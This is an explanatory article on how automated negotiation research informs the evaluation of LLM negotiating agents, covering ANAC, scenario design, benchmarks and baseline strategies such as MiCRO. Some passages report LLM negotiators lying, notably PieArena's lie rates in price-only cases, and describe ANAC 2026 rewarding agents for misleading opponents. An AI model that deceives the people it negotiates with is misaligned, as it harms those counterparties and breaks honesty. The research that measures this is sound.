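# What two decades of automated negotiation research teach about evaluating LLM agent cooperation

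## Automated negotiation and how it has been tested

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or an organisation. The program may face another program or a person. The idea dates from the 1980s, when electronic commerce was starting up, and researchers worked out its formal models in the 1990s (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, 2020). Researchers have tested their programs against one another at ANAC every year since 2010. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now bargain too, for both private users and firms. To judge whether an LLM bargains well or cooperates, evaluators have to answer questions that automated negotiation researchers have worked on for decades, beginning with what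 a good deal is.

### What makes a deal good

Suppose a workshop wants to buy a used lathe from a dealer. They have two issues to settle, the price (€800, €900 or €1,000) and the delivery time (one, two or four weeks), so there are nine possible deals. Researchers represent each party's preferences with a utility function, which gives every deal a number, usually from 0 to 1. The most common kind, an additive utility function, scores each issue separately, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the issue matters to that party, and adds up the results.

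Suppose each party scores its favourite option on an issue 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. The buyer has an urgent job, so it weights delivery 0.6 and price 0.4. The dealer cares mostly about money, so it weights price 0.7 and delivery 0.3, and it prefers later delivery. At €900 with delivery in one week, the buyer gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, and the dealer gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35.

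| Price | Delivery | Buyer's utility | Dealer's utility | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €800 | 1 week | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| €800 | 2 weeks | 0.70 | 0.15 | no |
| €800 | 4 weeks | 0.40 | 0.30 | no |
| €900 | 1 week | 0.80 | 0.35 | yes |
| €900 | 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| €900 | 4 weeks | 0.20 | 0.65 | no |
| €1,000 | 1 week | 0.60 | 0.70 | yes |
| €1,000 | 2 weeks | 0.30 | 0.85 | yes |
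| €1,000 | 4 weeks | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |

A price of €1,000 with delivery in one week gives the buyer 0.6 and the dealer 0.7, because each gets its way on the issue it cares about more. Both do better than under the obvious compromise of meeting in the middle on both issues, at €900 and two weeks, which gives each side 0.5. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Five of the nine deals are Pareto-efficient, including the two in which one side gets everything and the other nothing, so an efficient deal can still be very lopsided.

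A party's reservation value is the utility it gets if there is no deal. Suppose it is 0.4 for the buyer, who could repair an old machine instead, and 0.2 for the dealer. Then only three deals leave both better off than no deal: €900 in one week, €900 in two weeks, and €1,000 in one week.

To pick out one of them, researchers often use the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their reservation values. That product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for €1,000 in one week, 0.06 for €900 in one week and 0.03 for the middle deal. The product is small whenever either side gains little, and ANAC's organisers have used a simpler version, the product of the two utilities, to score fairness. However, the Nash solution takes the parties' alternatives as given. If the buyer finds a second dealer and its reservation value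 rises to 0.65, the solution becomes €900 in one week, the only deal that still leaves both sides better off, and the buyer saves €100.

The possible deals, the utility functions, the reservation values and any cost of delay together make up a scenario.

### Taking turns against the clock

In most of ANAC's contests, each agent knows the list of possible deals and its own utility function but not the other side's, so it doesn't know even which delivery date the other side prefers. The usual protocol is alternating offers, which *Genius* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) traces to work by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982. The parties take turns accepting the last offer or making a new one, until they reach a deal or a deadline passes. Some versions also let a party walk away.

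The buyer of the lathe might open with its ideal, €800 and one week, and the dealer might answer with its own, €1,000 and four weeks. The buyer then offers €900 and one week. This is a concession, an offer less favorable to the side making it than its earlier ones. The dealer concedes too, offering €1,000 and two weeks. The dealer has now asked for €1,000 twice but shortened the delivery time, so the buyer guesses that the dealer cares mainly about price. It offers €1,000 and one week, and the dealer accepts. Without that guess, the buyer might have offered €800 and two weeks, which is worth slightly more to it (0.7) than the accepted deal but leaves the dealer below its reservation value.

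Delay can make a deal worth less to both sides. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the discounting used in the 2011 competition, where two agents shared three minutes of real time. A deal struck at time *t*, measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, was worth its utility multiplied by *d* to the power *t*, where the discount factor *d* depended on the scenario. With *d* = 0.8, the buyer's 0.6 would shrink to 0.54 at half-time and 0.48 at the deadline. Half of the scenarios in the 2011 final had no discounting. In the harshest, *d* was 0.424, so a deal at the deadline kept only about 42% of its value. Because the time limit was in seconds, the number of offers an agent had left depended on how long its opponent took to respond, and no agent could know it in advance.

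### Inside a classical agent

Classical agents, the purpose-built programs that came before LLMs, usually have a bidding strategy for making offers, an acceptance strategy, and an opponent model. The opponent model is a running estimate of what the other side wants or how it will behave.

Agents mostly choose their bids by setting a target value that falls over time. Agent K, the winner in 2010, set its target at 1 − (1 − *E*) × *t*^α, where *E* is the value of the best offer it expects from its opponent, *t* is the fraction of time elapsed, and α controls how late the concessions come. If *E* is 0.6 and α is 2, the target is still 0.9 at half-time and reaches 0.6 only at the deadline. On each turn, Agent K proposed a random deal above the target.

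Agent K decided whether to accept an offer by estimating the chance that a better one would still come. Other agents used simple thresholds. BRAMAgent, a 2011 finalist from Ben-Gurion University, accepted nothing below 93% of its maximum utility during the first minute, but would accept 20% in the last five seconds. ValueModelAgent, from Bar-Ilan University, never accepted a utility below 0.7. As the buyer of the lathe, it would have rejected the offer of €1,000 and one week, and received only its reservation value of 0.4 unless the dealer conceded more.

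HardHeaded, which won in 2011, used a simple opponent model. It counted how often each option appeared in the opponent's offers, then used those counts to choose, among deals about equally good for itself, the one the opponent would probably like most. IAMhaggler2011 used a more complex statistical method to forecast the opponent's future offers, while TheNegotiator reached the same final with no opponent model. After seven years of contests, Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues concluded in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)* (2017) that opponent models mattered less than people had thought, that simple ones worked best, and that tough agents did better. These lessons come from programs that negotiated with each other and had time to exchange a great many offers, so they may not carry over to an opponent who writes five messages.

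### From Axelrod's tournaments to ANAC

Testing strategies by having them play one another is older than any of this work. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got 0. The fourteen entries and a program that chose at random played each other and copies of themselves in games of 200 rounds. Axelrod wanted practical advice on how to play, as he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, won by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs.

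Tit for Tat, which many readers took to be a good strategy in general, does worse in the first tournament under a different format or scoring rule. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the original scores to replay that tournament as a two-stage contest, in which the winners of three groups meet in a final. They tried all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for Tat won 11% of these contests and the original runner-up won 30%. When they counted pairings won rather than points, Tit for Tat came last, since it can never outscore the player it faces. These rankings differ even though the programs and their moves were the same throughout, which is reason to be careful with any single ranking of negotiating agents.

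Players in the prisoner's dilemma also have nothing to haggle over. The Trading Agent Competition, first held in the summer of 2000, resembled commerce more closely. Each program acted as a travel agent, buying flights and hotel rooms for its clients in simultaneous online auctions and trading entertainment tickets. Its score was the clients' satisfaction minus what it had spent. The organisers wanted common problems and standard benchmarks, according to their call for entries, the *ICMAS-00 Trading Agents Competition Announcement*. But the programs traded through auctions and did not negotiate one-to-one.

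Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University, with their colleagues, built GENIUS, a simulation platform for one-to-one bargaining. TU Delft notes that it had won an award by 2008. GENIUS came with a collection of scenarios and agents, so newcomers could test a program against other people's agents as well as their own. Lin and colleagues objected to testing on a single kind of negotiation. When they wrote, the collection held only seven sets of issues and six strategies, though the largest set allowed more than seven million deals.

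ANAC grew out of the same complaint. Jonker and colleagues write that researchers before ANAC claimed improvements because their agents did well in "rather specific example domains". Baarslag and colleagues add that the opponents in such tests were often simple strategies, such as ones that concede on a fixed timetable, and that results were hard to compare because every group had its own set-up. Many agents also relied on some knowledge of the opponent's preferences, which real negotiators seldom have. ANAC's entrants faced opponents and scenarios they had not seen. Seven teams took part in 2010. By 2025 there were 42 teams, with 142 researchers, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

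The organisers have kept changing the rules, partly to make the contest more realistic and partly because the gains on the original problem were shrinking. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) describes the early changes. The *ANAC Competition* page in the manual for NegMAS, the software the contest now runs on, covers the years to 2025.

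| Year | New in the main league |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Two parties, additive utilities, three minutes for each agent |
| 2011 | One shared three-minute clock; deals can lose value over time |
| 2012 | Reservation values |
| 2013 | Agents may use what they learned in earlier negotiations |
| 2014 | Very large scenarios with non-additive utilities |
| 2015 | Three parties |
| 2019 | Agents see only a partial ranking of their own side's preferences |
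| 2020 | Agents may pay to learn more about those preferences |
| 2024 | Agents know the opponent's utility function |
| 2025 | One agent strikes a series of linked deals with several opponents |
| 2026 | Agents earn extra for misleading the opponent |

Average scores from different years therefore cannot be compared. The agents can still be reused, however. The organisers publish the entrants' code, and NegMAS can run many of them from as far back as 2010, so an evaluator can test a new agent against many old ones. Alongside the main league, ANAC added contests against human partners and in the board game Diplomacy in 2017, and a supply-chain market in 2019. ANAC (2026) has announced a league for 2027 in which an agent and a person bargain as one team.

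### Language models as negotiators

ANAC now uses LLMs as well. In the 2026 contest against human partners, entrants could build an agent by rewriting a language model's prompts or by assembling the three classical parts as before. The agent and the human still took turns making offers, but the agent could send text with its offers. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* also provided for an early round in which LLMs with adjusted personalities would stand in for the humans.

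An LLM agent, meaning the model together with its prompt, tools and surrounding program, differs from a classical agent in two ways that matter for testing. First, it bargains in free text. Classical agents in the main league can send only offers, but an LLM can also argue, promise, bluff or reveal its reservation value, and its words need not match the deal it proposes. Second, it was not built for this one game. HardHeaded's programmers wrote it to maximise a score that it could calculate exactly, while an LLM typically reads about its interests in a prompt and brings habits from its training, so a bad result may mean that it bargained badly or that it misread the instructions.

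An LLM agent also makes few offers. BRAMAgent repeated the deal that was best for it in its first ten offers while it gathered data on the opponent, and an LLM may have finished the whole negotiation by then. An opponent model that counts the options in the other side's offers has little data to use in such a short exchange. A three-minute time limit would largely measure how fast the LLM produces text.

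### What "cooperation" can mean

Reports on bargaining agents use "cooperative" to mean different things. Sometimes it means only that the agent reaches deals. By that standard, an agent that accepts every offer is perfect, even if it buys the lathe for €1,000 and four weeks. That deal gives the buyer a utility of 0, while walking away would have given it 0.4.

Cooperation can also mean enlarging the joint gain. Lin and colleagues use the word this way, for agents that try to maximise the parties' combined utility. In the lathe example, the middle deal has a combined utility of 1.0 and €1,000 in one week has 1.3, so two agents that settle in the middle reach agreement but miss 0.3 of the possible joint gain. ANAC has long given separate prizes for individual and joint results, and different agents can win them. In 2019 AgentGG had the highest average individual utility but came fifth on the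 product of both sides' utilities. The winner on the product, winkyAgent, came seventh on individual utility.

Agreement rates and efficiency tests can fail to detect a lack of restraint towards a weaker party. Suppose the buyer's old machine breaks down for good and the buyer's reservation value drops to 0.1. A dealer who finds out can hold out for €1,000 and two weeks, which gives the dealer 0.85 and the buyer 0.3. Both still do better than with no deal, and the deal is Pareto-efficient, so neither measure would show a problem. A restrained dealer would settle for 0.7, as before. The hard bargain also lowers the joint total in this case, but if price were the only issue, it could move money from the buyer to the dealer without changing the total.

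The older competitions offer the least guidance on restraint, because their entrants were trying to win. Baarslag and colleagues reported in 2015 that agents which were too nice got exploited. The 2026 main league went further by rewarding deception. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the two agents split an extra point, with the larger share going to the one that had read the other's preferences more accurately, so an agent could gain by sending misleading offers. That is fair play between programs in a contest, but an evaluator who used the same scoring for an LLM that haggles with a customer over a refund would be rewarding it for deceiving the customer.

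## Choosing the negotiation scenarios

An evaluator comparing two agents could have them negotiate over the lathe, with its nine possible deals, or over a contract with hundreds of thousands. The contract is not necessarily the harder test, because in ANAC's results size mattered less than how strongly the parties' interests conflicted. Many scenarios also hardly distinguished good agents from bad ones. LLMs are harder still to evaluate because they can sometimes guess an acceptable deal from the scenario's description without negotiating.

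### What makes a scenario hard

The number of possible deals grows quickly with the number of issues. Eight issues with five options each allow 390,625 deals, so an agent that makes random offers is unlikely to find an efficient one. ANAC's agents could often find one anyway by exchanging tens of thousands of offers. LLM agents make too few offers to do this, so even a few hundred possible deals may be hard for them to search.

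Opposition is the strength of the conflict between the parties' interests. To measure it, Baarslag and colleagues treat each deal as a point whose coordinates are the two parties' utilities, *U*₁ and *U*₂. They take the distance from (1, 1), where both sides would get everything they want, to the closest possible deal:

opposition = the smallest value, over all deals, of √((1 − *U*₁)² + (1 − *U*₂)²)

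For the lathe, the closest deal is €1,000 in one week, with utilities of 0.6 and 0.7, so the opposition is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. If price were the only issue, the closest deal would be €900, worth 0.5 to each side, and the opposition would rise to 0.71.

Scenarios also differ in how much value a careless deal wastes. The measure is the distance from each deal to the nearest Pareto-efficient one, averaged over all deals, and it is about 0.12 for the lathe. Where it is high, most deals waste value that both sides could have had, so agents gain a lot by searching. Discounting reduces that gain because it penalises a long search.

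The eight scenarios in the 2011 final varied widely on all of these. In the table, a discount factor of 1 means no discounting, and the last column shows the lowest average score among the eight finalists divided by the highest.

| Scenario | Deals | Opposition | Discount factor | Mean distance to an efficient deal | Lowest score as % of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or Die | 3 | 0.840 | 1 | 0.000 | 24% |
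| Laptop | 27 | 0.160 | 0.424 | 0.295 | 84% |
| Company Acquisition | 384 | 0.117 | 0.688 | 0.121 | 92% |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.191 | 0.806 | 0.492 | 87% |
| Amsterdam Trip | 3,024 | 0.223 | 1 | 0.254 | 80% |
| Camera | 3,600 | 0.219 | 0.891 | 0.450 | 82% |
| Car | 15,625 | 0.092 | 1 | 0.136 | 82% |
| Energy | 390,625 | 0.445 | 1 | 0.149 | 5% |

In six scenarios, the worst finalist scored at least about 80% as much as the best. The two exceptions, Nice or Die and Energy, are the smallest and largest scenarios and have by far the strongest opposition. In Nice or Die, the agents can settle for 0.3 each, or one can take 1 and leave the other 0.16. In Energy, a power distributor and a large customer negotiate cuts in consumption through the day, and two copies of HardHeaded, the overall winner, never reached a deal. In Car, both sides can get more than 90% of what they want, so it is hard to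 do badly.

Some of the spread comes from one agent, ValueModelAgent, which refused anything below 0.7 and came last in both high-opposition scenarios. Without it, the lowest score would be 53% of the highest in Nice or Die and 63% in Energy, still a much wider gap than in the other six scenarios. The researchers found no clear link between discounting and the spread of scores. However, the two most heavily discounted scenarios were also small and had weak opposition, so agents could agree early and lose little. Eight scenarios are too few to separate the effects of discounting, size and opposition.

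The choice of scenario can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Gahboninho had the best score in Energy and the worst in Grocery, while ValueModelAgent did the opposite. After six years of contests, Baarslag and colleagues concluded that no strategy beat all the others in every scenario.

With LLMs, the scenario can change an agent's conduct as well as its score. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate cases adapted from business-school courses and used other language models to judge whether the negotiators lied. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in cases with several issues to trade and 46.8% in cases with only a price to settle. The researchers suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss has little to argue with except claims about costs or rival quotes, which are hard to check. Evaluators who used only one kind of case could have judged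 the same model fairly honest or very deceptive, depending on which kind they chose.

### Letting the contestants write the scenarios

Each team in ANAC 2011 submitted a scenario along with its agent, which gave the contest variety and kept the organisers from favouring a particular kind of agent. The rules banned agents built to recognise a particular scenario, and the finalists' scenarios changed after the qualifying round so that nobody could tune an agent to them.

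This removed one bias but introduced another. Most teams submitted fairly small, cooperative scenarios, presumably in part because they are easier to design. When both sides can easily get high utility, an agent loses little by refusing to concede, so the set favoured stubborn agents. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) recounts later evidence that ANAC's usual scenarios are too easy, in which a very simple strategy called MiCRO beat top agents from several years. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) makes its tournament harder in another way, by varying the number of rivals an agent has and the scarcity of trading partners while keeping each one-to-one exchange fairly simple.

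An evaluator can have outsiders write the scenarios and still control the mix, for example by asking them for a set number of scenarios with strong opposition.

### Six parties and 720 deals

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a published classroom exercise into a test for LLMs. A company wants to build a sports complex and negotiates with five other parties, including a funder, an environmental group and a labour union. They must settle five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, adding up to at most 100 for any deal, and a minimum score it needs. The agents take 24 turns in all, and then the company proposes a final deal. The deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including the company and the funder, get their minimum. The researchers count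 55 deals that pass, including 12 that give all six parties their minimum.

When copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, played all six parties, the final deal passed in 81% of games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. The researchers could make the game harder without rewriting it by raising the parties' minimum scores. GPT-4's success rate fell to 65% when only 30 deals could pass, and to 30% when only 17 could.

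Abdelnabi and colleagues also asked each agent to guess the other parties' favourite options before anyone had spoken. GPT-4 was right 61% of the time, which they took as a sign of common-sense reasoning about other people's goals. This result also meant that an agent might not need to negotiate to find out what the others wanted.

### Negotiating with nobody

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam have since rerun the test. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) kept only the company's agent, which read the rules, thought about them and proposed a final deal. In ten runs with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the deal passed 90% of the time when the agent thought once and 80% when it thought six times. The pass rate was also 80% with all six agents talking.

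Two features of the game help to explain this. The description that every agent reads names an "Environmental League" worried about dolphins and says that other cities want compensation, so the company can guess what the other parties will accept. A program also votes for those parties, accepting any deal that meets their minimum, so what they say matters only if it changes the company's proposal.

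Negotiation helped in some versions of the game. With a prompt that asked for more steps of reasoning, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 70% of games with the other agents and 30% alone, while Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in every game in both conditions. When the game included greedy agents, Qwen succeeded in 30% of games with negotiation and none without it. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' own runs, adding a saboteur cut GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 63%, which suggests that GPT-4 responded to what the others said. So the game can involve negotiation, but a high score doesn't prove that the agents negotiated.

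García and colleagues also found that the agents had little reason to look beyond the first acceptable deal. They counted 77 acceptable deals in the original game, of which 62 were Pareto-efficient, meaning that no party could gain without another losing. The agents had more reason to keep looking in one of the three extra games, where only 34 of 89 acceptable deals were efficient.

### Rankings that change with the game

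The second team, Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, asked whether the test can show which of two models negotiates better. They ran three models 20 times on each game. They also wrote a simple rule that uses no language. Each party in turn takes the last deal and changes issues in random order until the deal meets that party's minimum. The table gives the percentage of final deals that passed.

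| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| New game 1 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| New game 2 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| New game 3 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

Mistral-Small was the best of the three models in the second new game and failed every time in the third. With 20 runs, a gap between 25% and 35% could easily be chance, but a gap between 0% and 55% is unlikely to be. The simple rule beat all three models in two of the four games. Prompts also made a large difference. Across 16 prompt versions, GPT-4o mini's success rate on the original game ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen's from 80% to 95%.

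The new games were meant to add variety, but Pollo and colleagues found that all of them were about construction projects. They ran the original scenario-writing prompt ten more times and got a construction project every time. After they removed words such as "project" and "resources", the prompt also produced a dispute over military spending and the planning of a conference. The original game was also becoming too easy. Two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 passed in 95% and 90% of games.

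The test's measure of leaked secrets was also unreliable. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether agents revealed their scores. Pollo and colleagues traced most of the leaks in their own runs to formatting. If a model left out the tags around its public answer, the program sent its private notes to everyone. The judge could also miss these failures, which García and colleagues found in 45.8% of turns by one small Qwen model, while the judge reported leaks in 7.3%. Pollo and colleagues' replacement measure looks for stray tags, so it would not catch an agent that states its minimum score in an ordinary sentence.

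The two teams even disagree about how many deals are acceptable in the original game: one counts 77 and the other 55. The difference may come from a ten-point allowance for the company, which Pollo and colleagues found in the scoring code and left out. A computer can list all 720 deals in a moment, so evaluators can settle such questions before they run any models.

### Testing the scenarios first

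These failures suggest some checks to make before using a scenario. The most basic is to run a few agents of clearly different quality and see whether their scores differ. Whether they do can depend on the measure. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models haggled over a price with a programmed counterpart. When a deal was possible, 12 of them reached one at least 95% of the time, but their average share of the available gain ranged from 52% to 69%. The ranking of 11 models also stayed much the same when the researchers replaced their invented prices with real ones from Amazon, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Each model played hundreds of negotiations against the same counterpart, which may be why this ranking held up better than the one in the scoreable games.

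To see whether a scenario requires interaction, an evaluator can repeat García and colleagues' experiment and have one agent propose a deal without hearing from the others. If the agent does about as well alone as it does when negotiating, the scenario mostly measures how well it guesses. Leaving the other side's likely wishes out of the description and letting the other agents cast their own votes would make interaction matter more.

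A set of scenarios should also include some in which the right result is no deal. The scoreable games had none, and their standard prompt told agents that reaching agreement was very important. Such a scenario is easy to make. If the lathe buyer has another offer worth 0.65 and the dealer has one worth 0.4, none of the nine deals is better for both than walking away.

Such cases need care, because an agent can pass by respecting its limit until time runs out, without noticing that agreement is impossible. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 600 negotiations in which no deal could suit both sides, and only one model agreed to any deal, in about one of its 600 negotiations. Three simple programs that concede by a fixed percentage never agreed to one, because they never go past their own limit. The models did differ in how often they recognised that no deal was possible and left, which Zhang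 and colleagues counted separately. Not every model reliably respects its limit. Zhu and colleagues used a no-deal case to screen out models that would not reliably walk away, yet ERNIE-4.5, one of the 13 models they kept, had a compliance rate of only 95%.

Finally, the scenario may have been in a model's training data. The exercise behind the scoreable games dates from 1985, and the games are now public. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 rename the parties and issues, and its success rate barely changed, from 81% to 86%. That is some evidence against word-for-word memory, but each party's scores for the options stayed the same, so a model that remembered what each kind of party wants would still have had an advantage. Zhu and colleagues argue that head-to-head negotiation has no fixed answer to memorise, because the result depends on both sides. This is convincing for two agents bargaining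 over a price, but less so for a case with several issues, where the most valuable package is fixed and could have been in the training data.

Changing the preferences is a stronger test than changing the names. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) does this in a controlled way. Its twenty scenarios have different preferences but the same five parties, and each has eight to ten deals that every honest party would accept. An evaluator can also make some preferences unusual. For example, a lathe dealer who is short of storage space would want early delivery, but an agent that relied on memory or a stereotype would keep offering to wait.

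## Choosing simple strategies and computed optima as baselines

An LLM agent that buys lathes at an average utility of 0.6 may bargain well, or it may have met dealers who give in to everyone. To find out, an evaluator can compare its score with that of a baseline, another buyer that faces the same dealers in the same scenarios. The baseline can be a program of a few lines, which a capable agent ought to beat, or a computed optimum, which estimates the most that a player could have got. One such simple program has matched or beaten ANAC's best agents, and comparison with a computed optimum has shown how much utility LLMs can miss even when they close nearly every deal.

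### Players with a fixed rule

The Hardliner offers its own best deal on every turn and accepts nothing less. If a player's target is the lowest utility it will ask for or accept at time *t*, the Hardliner's is simply

target(*t*) = 1

As the lathe dealer, it would insist until the deadline on €1,000 and four weeks, and the buyer could do no better than walk away.

The Random Walker proposes each of the *K* possible deals with probability 1/*K*. If it played the lathe buyer, a third of its offers would be worse than no deal. An LLM that scores no better than the Random Walker has probably misunderstood its instructions.

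Between these extremes are players whose target falls on a timetable, a family that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described in 1998. A common version is

target(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *m*) × *t*^(1/*e*)

where *t* runs from 0 to 1, *m* is the lowest utility the player will go down to, and *e* sets the pace. With *e* below 1 the player holds out and gives way near the end. This is called Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for firm first offers. With *e* = 1 the target falls in a straight line, and with *e* above 1 the player is a Conceder, which gives away most of its ground early. These are the targets of a lathe buyer who will go down to 0.4:

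| Time elapsed | Boulware (*e* = 0.2) | Linear (*e* = 1) | Conceder (*e* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Agent K's target followed the same curve, but the fixed versions do not adjust to the opponent. These fixed versions are easy to use with LLMs because *t* can be the share of turns used rather than the seconds elapsed.

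Choosing *e* is difficult. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (de Jonge, 2022) explains that the best strategy depends on what the other agents do. If all opponents concede on a fixed schedule, an agent does best to predict how far each will go and wait for that. If all opponents are waiting and adapting in this way, it does best to be stubborn, because they will give in. Beating a Conceder is therefore weak evidence of an LLM's negotiating skill, and evaluators who use this family should run several values of *e* and report the best of them.

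### MiCRO, one step at a time

De Jonge's own strategy has no pace to choose. MiCRO stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, and it works like this:

1. Before the talks, rank all possible deals from best to worst for oneself.
2. On each turn, count the different deals the opponent has proposed so far and the different deals one has proposed oneself. If the opponent's count is at least as high, propose the next deal on the list. Otherwise, repeat an earlier proposal at random.
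3. Accept an offer if it is at least as good as the lowest deal one would be willing to propose at that moment.

MiCRO also never proposes or accepts an offer below its reservation value. It keeps no model of the opponent, and it needs only a ranking of the possible offers by its own preferences, not a utility function.

Suppose the lathe buyer and the dealer both use MiCRO and only the five Pareto-efficient deals are available. The buyer's top three deals, in order, are €800 and one week, €900 and one week, and €1,000 and one week. The dealer's top three are €1,000 and four weeks, €1,000 and two weeks, and €1,000 and one week.

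| Turn | Player | Value to it of the last offer | Lowest value it would now propose | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | – | 1.00 | Offers €800, 1 week |
| 2 | Dealer | 0.00 | 1.00 | Offers €1,000, 4 weeks |
| 3 | Buyer | 0.00 | 0.80 | Offers €900, 1 week |
| 4 | Dealer | 0.35 | 0.85 | Offers €1,000, 2 weeks |
| 5 | Buyer | 0.30 | 0.60 | Offers €1,000, 1 week |
| 6 | Dealer | 0.70 | 0.70 | Accepts |

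They end up at the Nash solution, although neither of them estimated what the other wanted.

A stubborn opponent gains nothing from MiCRO. If the dealer were a Hardliner, a MiCRO buyer would make two different offers and then repeat them until time ran out. But MiCRO doesn't gain much from a soft opponent. Suppose the dealer moves one step down its list on every turn, whatever the buyer does, and stops at €900 and one week. A buyer who made no concessions would get that deal, worth 0.8, while a MiCRO buyer would match each of the dealer's concessions and agree to a deal worth 0.6.

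### MiCRO against ANAC's best agents

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top three or four agents from each of four ANAC contests, using scenarios from 2012 and 2013. Every agent negotiated with every other agent and with a copy of itself. The table gives average utilities.

| Opponents from | Scenarios | MiCRO | Best opponent | MiCRO, without self-play | Best opponent, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
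| 2012 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

MiCRO came first or tied for first every time, and it also beat two Boulware agents. The margins are small, though, and part of the lead comes from MiCRO doing well against its own copy. Two copies always agreed within 80 seconds, even in the Energy scenario, where HardHeaded could not reach a deal with itself. The comparisons with the 2012 and 2013 agents are the fairest, because the 2018 agents were written for three-party talks and the 2019 agents were written to negotiate while unsure of their own preferences.

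Still, these opponents used opponent models and machine learning, and MiCRO used neither. De Jonge concludes that ANAC's standard scenarios can't show the value of opponent models, not that such models are useless. He argues that anyone who keeps using those scenarios should at least include MiCRO in the comparison.

The experiments also showed that if one side uses MiCRO, the other side does best by using it too. Both sides using MiCRO is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by switching alone, but only among the few agents tested. In the tests against the 2018 agents, there was a second equilibrium in which both sides use Beta One, but each gets 0.71 instead of 0.75.

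A strategy can be stable in this sense and still not win tournaments. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* reports that MiCRO finished ninth of 19 in ANAC's 2022 contest and second of 15 in 2023. De Jonge had warned in *MiCRO Agent 2022* (2022), the note describing his entry, that MiCRO might not score very high when weak agents took part, since other agents would take more from them. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, analysed the 2022 contest, where agents met each opponent 50 times and could learn from earlier meetings. The learning agents did clearly better on average, but MiCRO, which does not learn, formed the equilibrium. An LLM agent can therefore outscore MiCRO by taking more from weak opponents, so it is worth comparing their scores against each opponent as well as overall.

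### Balanced scenarios

MiCRO is a crude rule, but two players using it reach a deal near the Nash solution because they go down their lists at the same speed. In the five-deal example, they meet at €1,000 and one week, which is third on both lists. De Jonge calls the lowest utilities that the two players come down to the balance values. He showed that if an efficient deal is equally far down both lists, its utilities equal the balance values.

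Most of ANAC's scenarios are close to this. De Jonge computed the balance values for the 35 scenarios of 2012 and 2013, with reservation values set to 0. Both parties' values were within 0.1 of the Nash solution in 29 scenarios, and within 0.05 in 20. He saw no obvious reason for this.

The balance is easy to break. Suppose the dealer can also deliver at €1,000 on three dates between two and four weeks. All three deals are worse for the buyer than walking away, but they push €1,000 and one week from third to sixth on the dealer's list. Now the buyer makes its three acceptable offers while the dealer is still working through late delivery dates. The buyer can't go lower, the dealer stops because it has heard nothing new, and the talks fail, even though a good deal was available and both parties valued it as much as before. Before using MiCRO as a baseline, an evaluator should therefore run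 a quick computation to check where the Nash solution ranks on each list. If all the scenarios are balanced, MiCRO will look better than it is, and agents that work out what the other side wants will get little credit for it.

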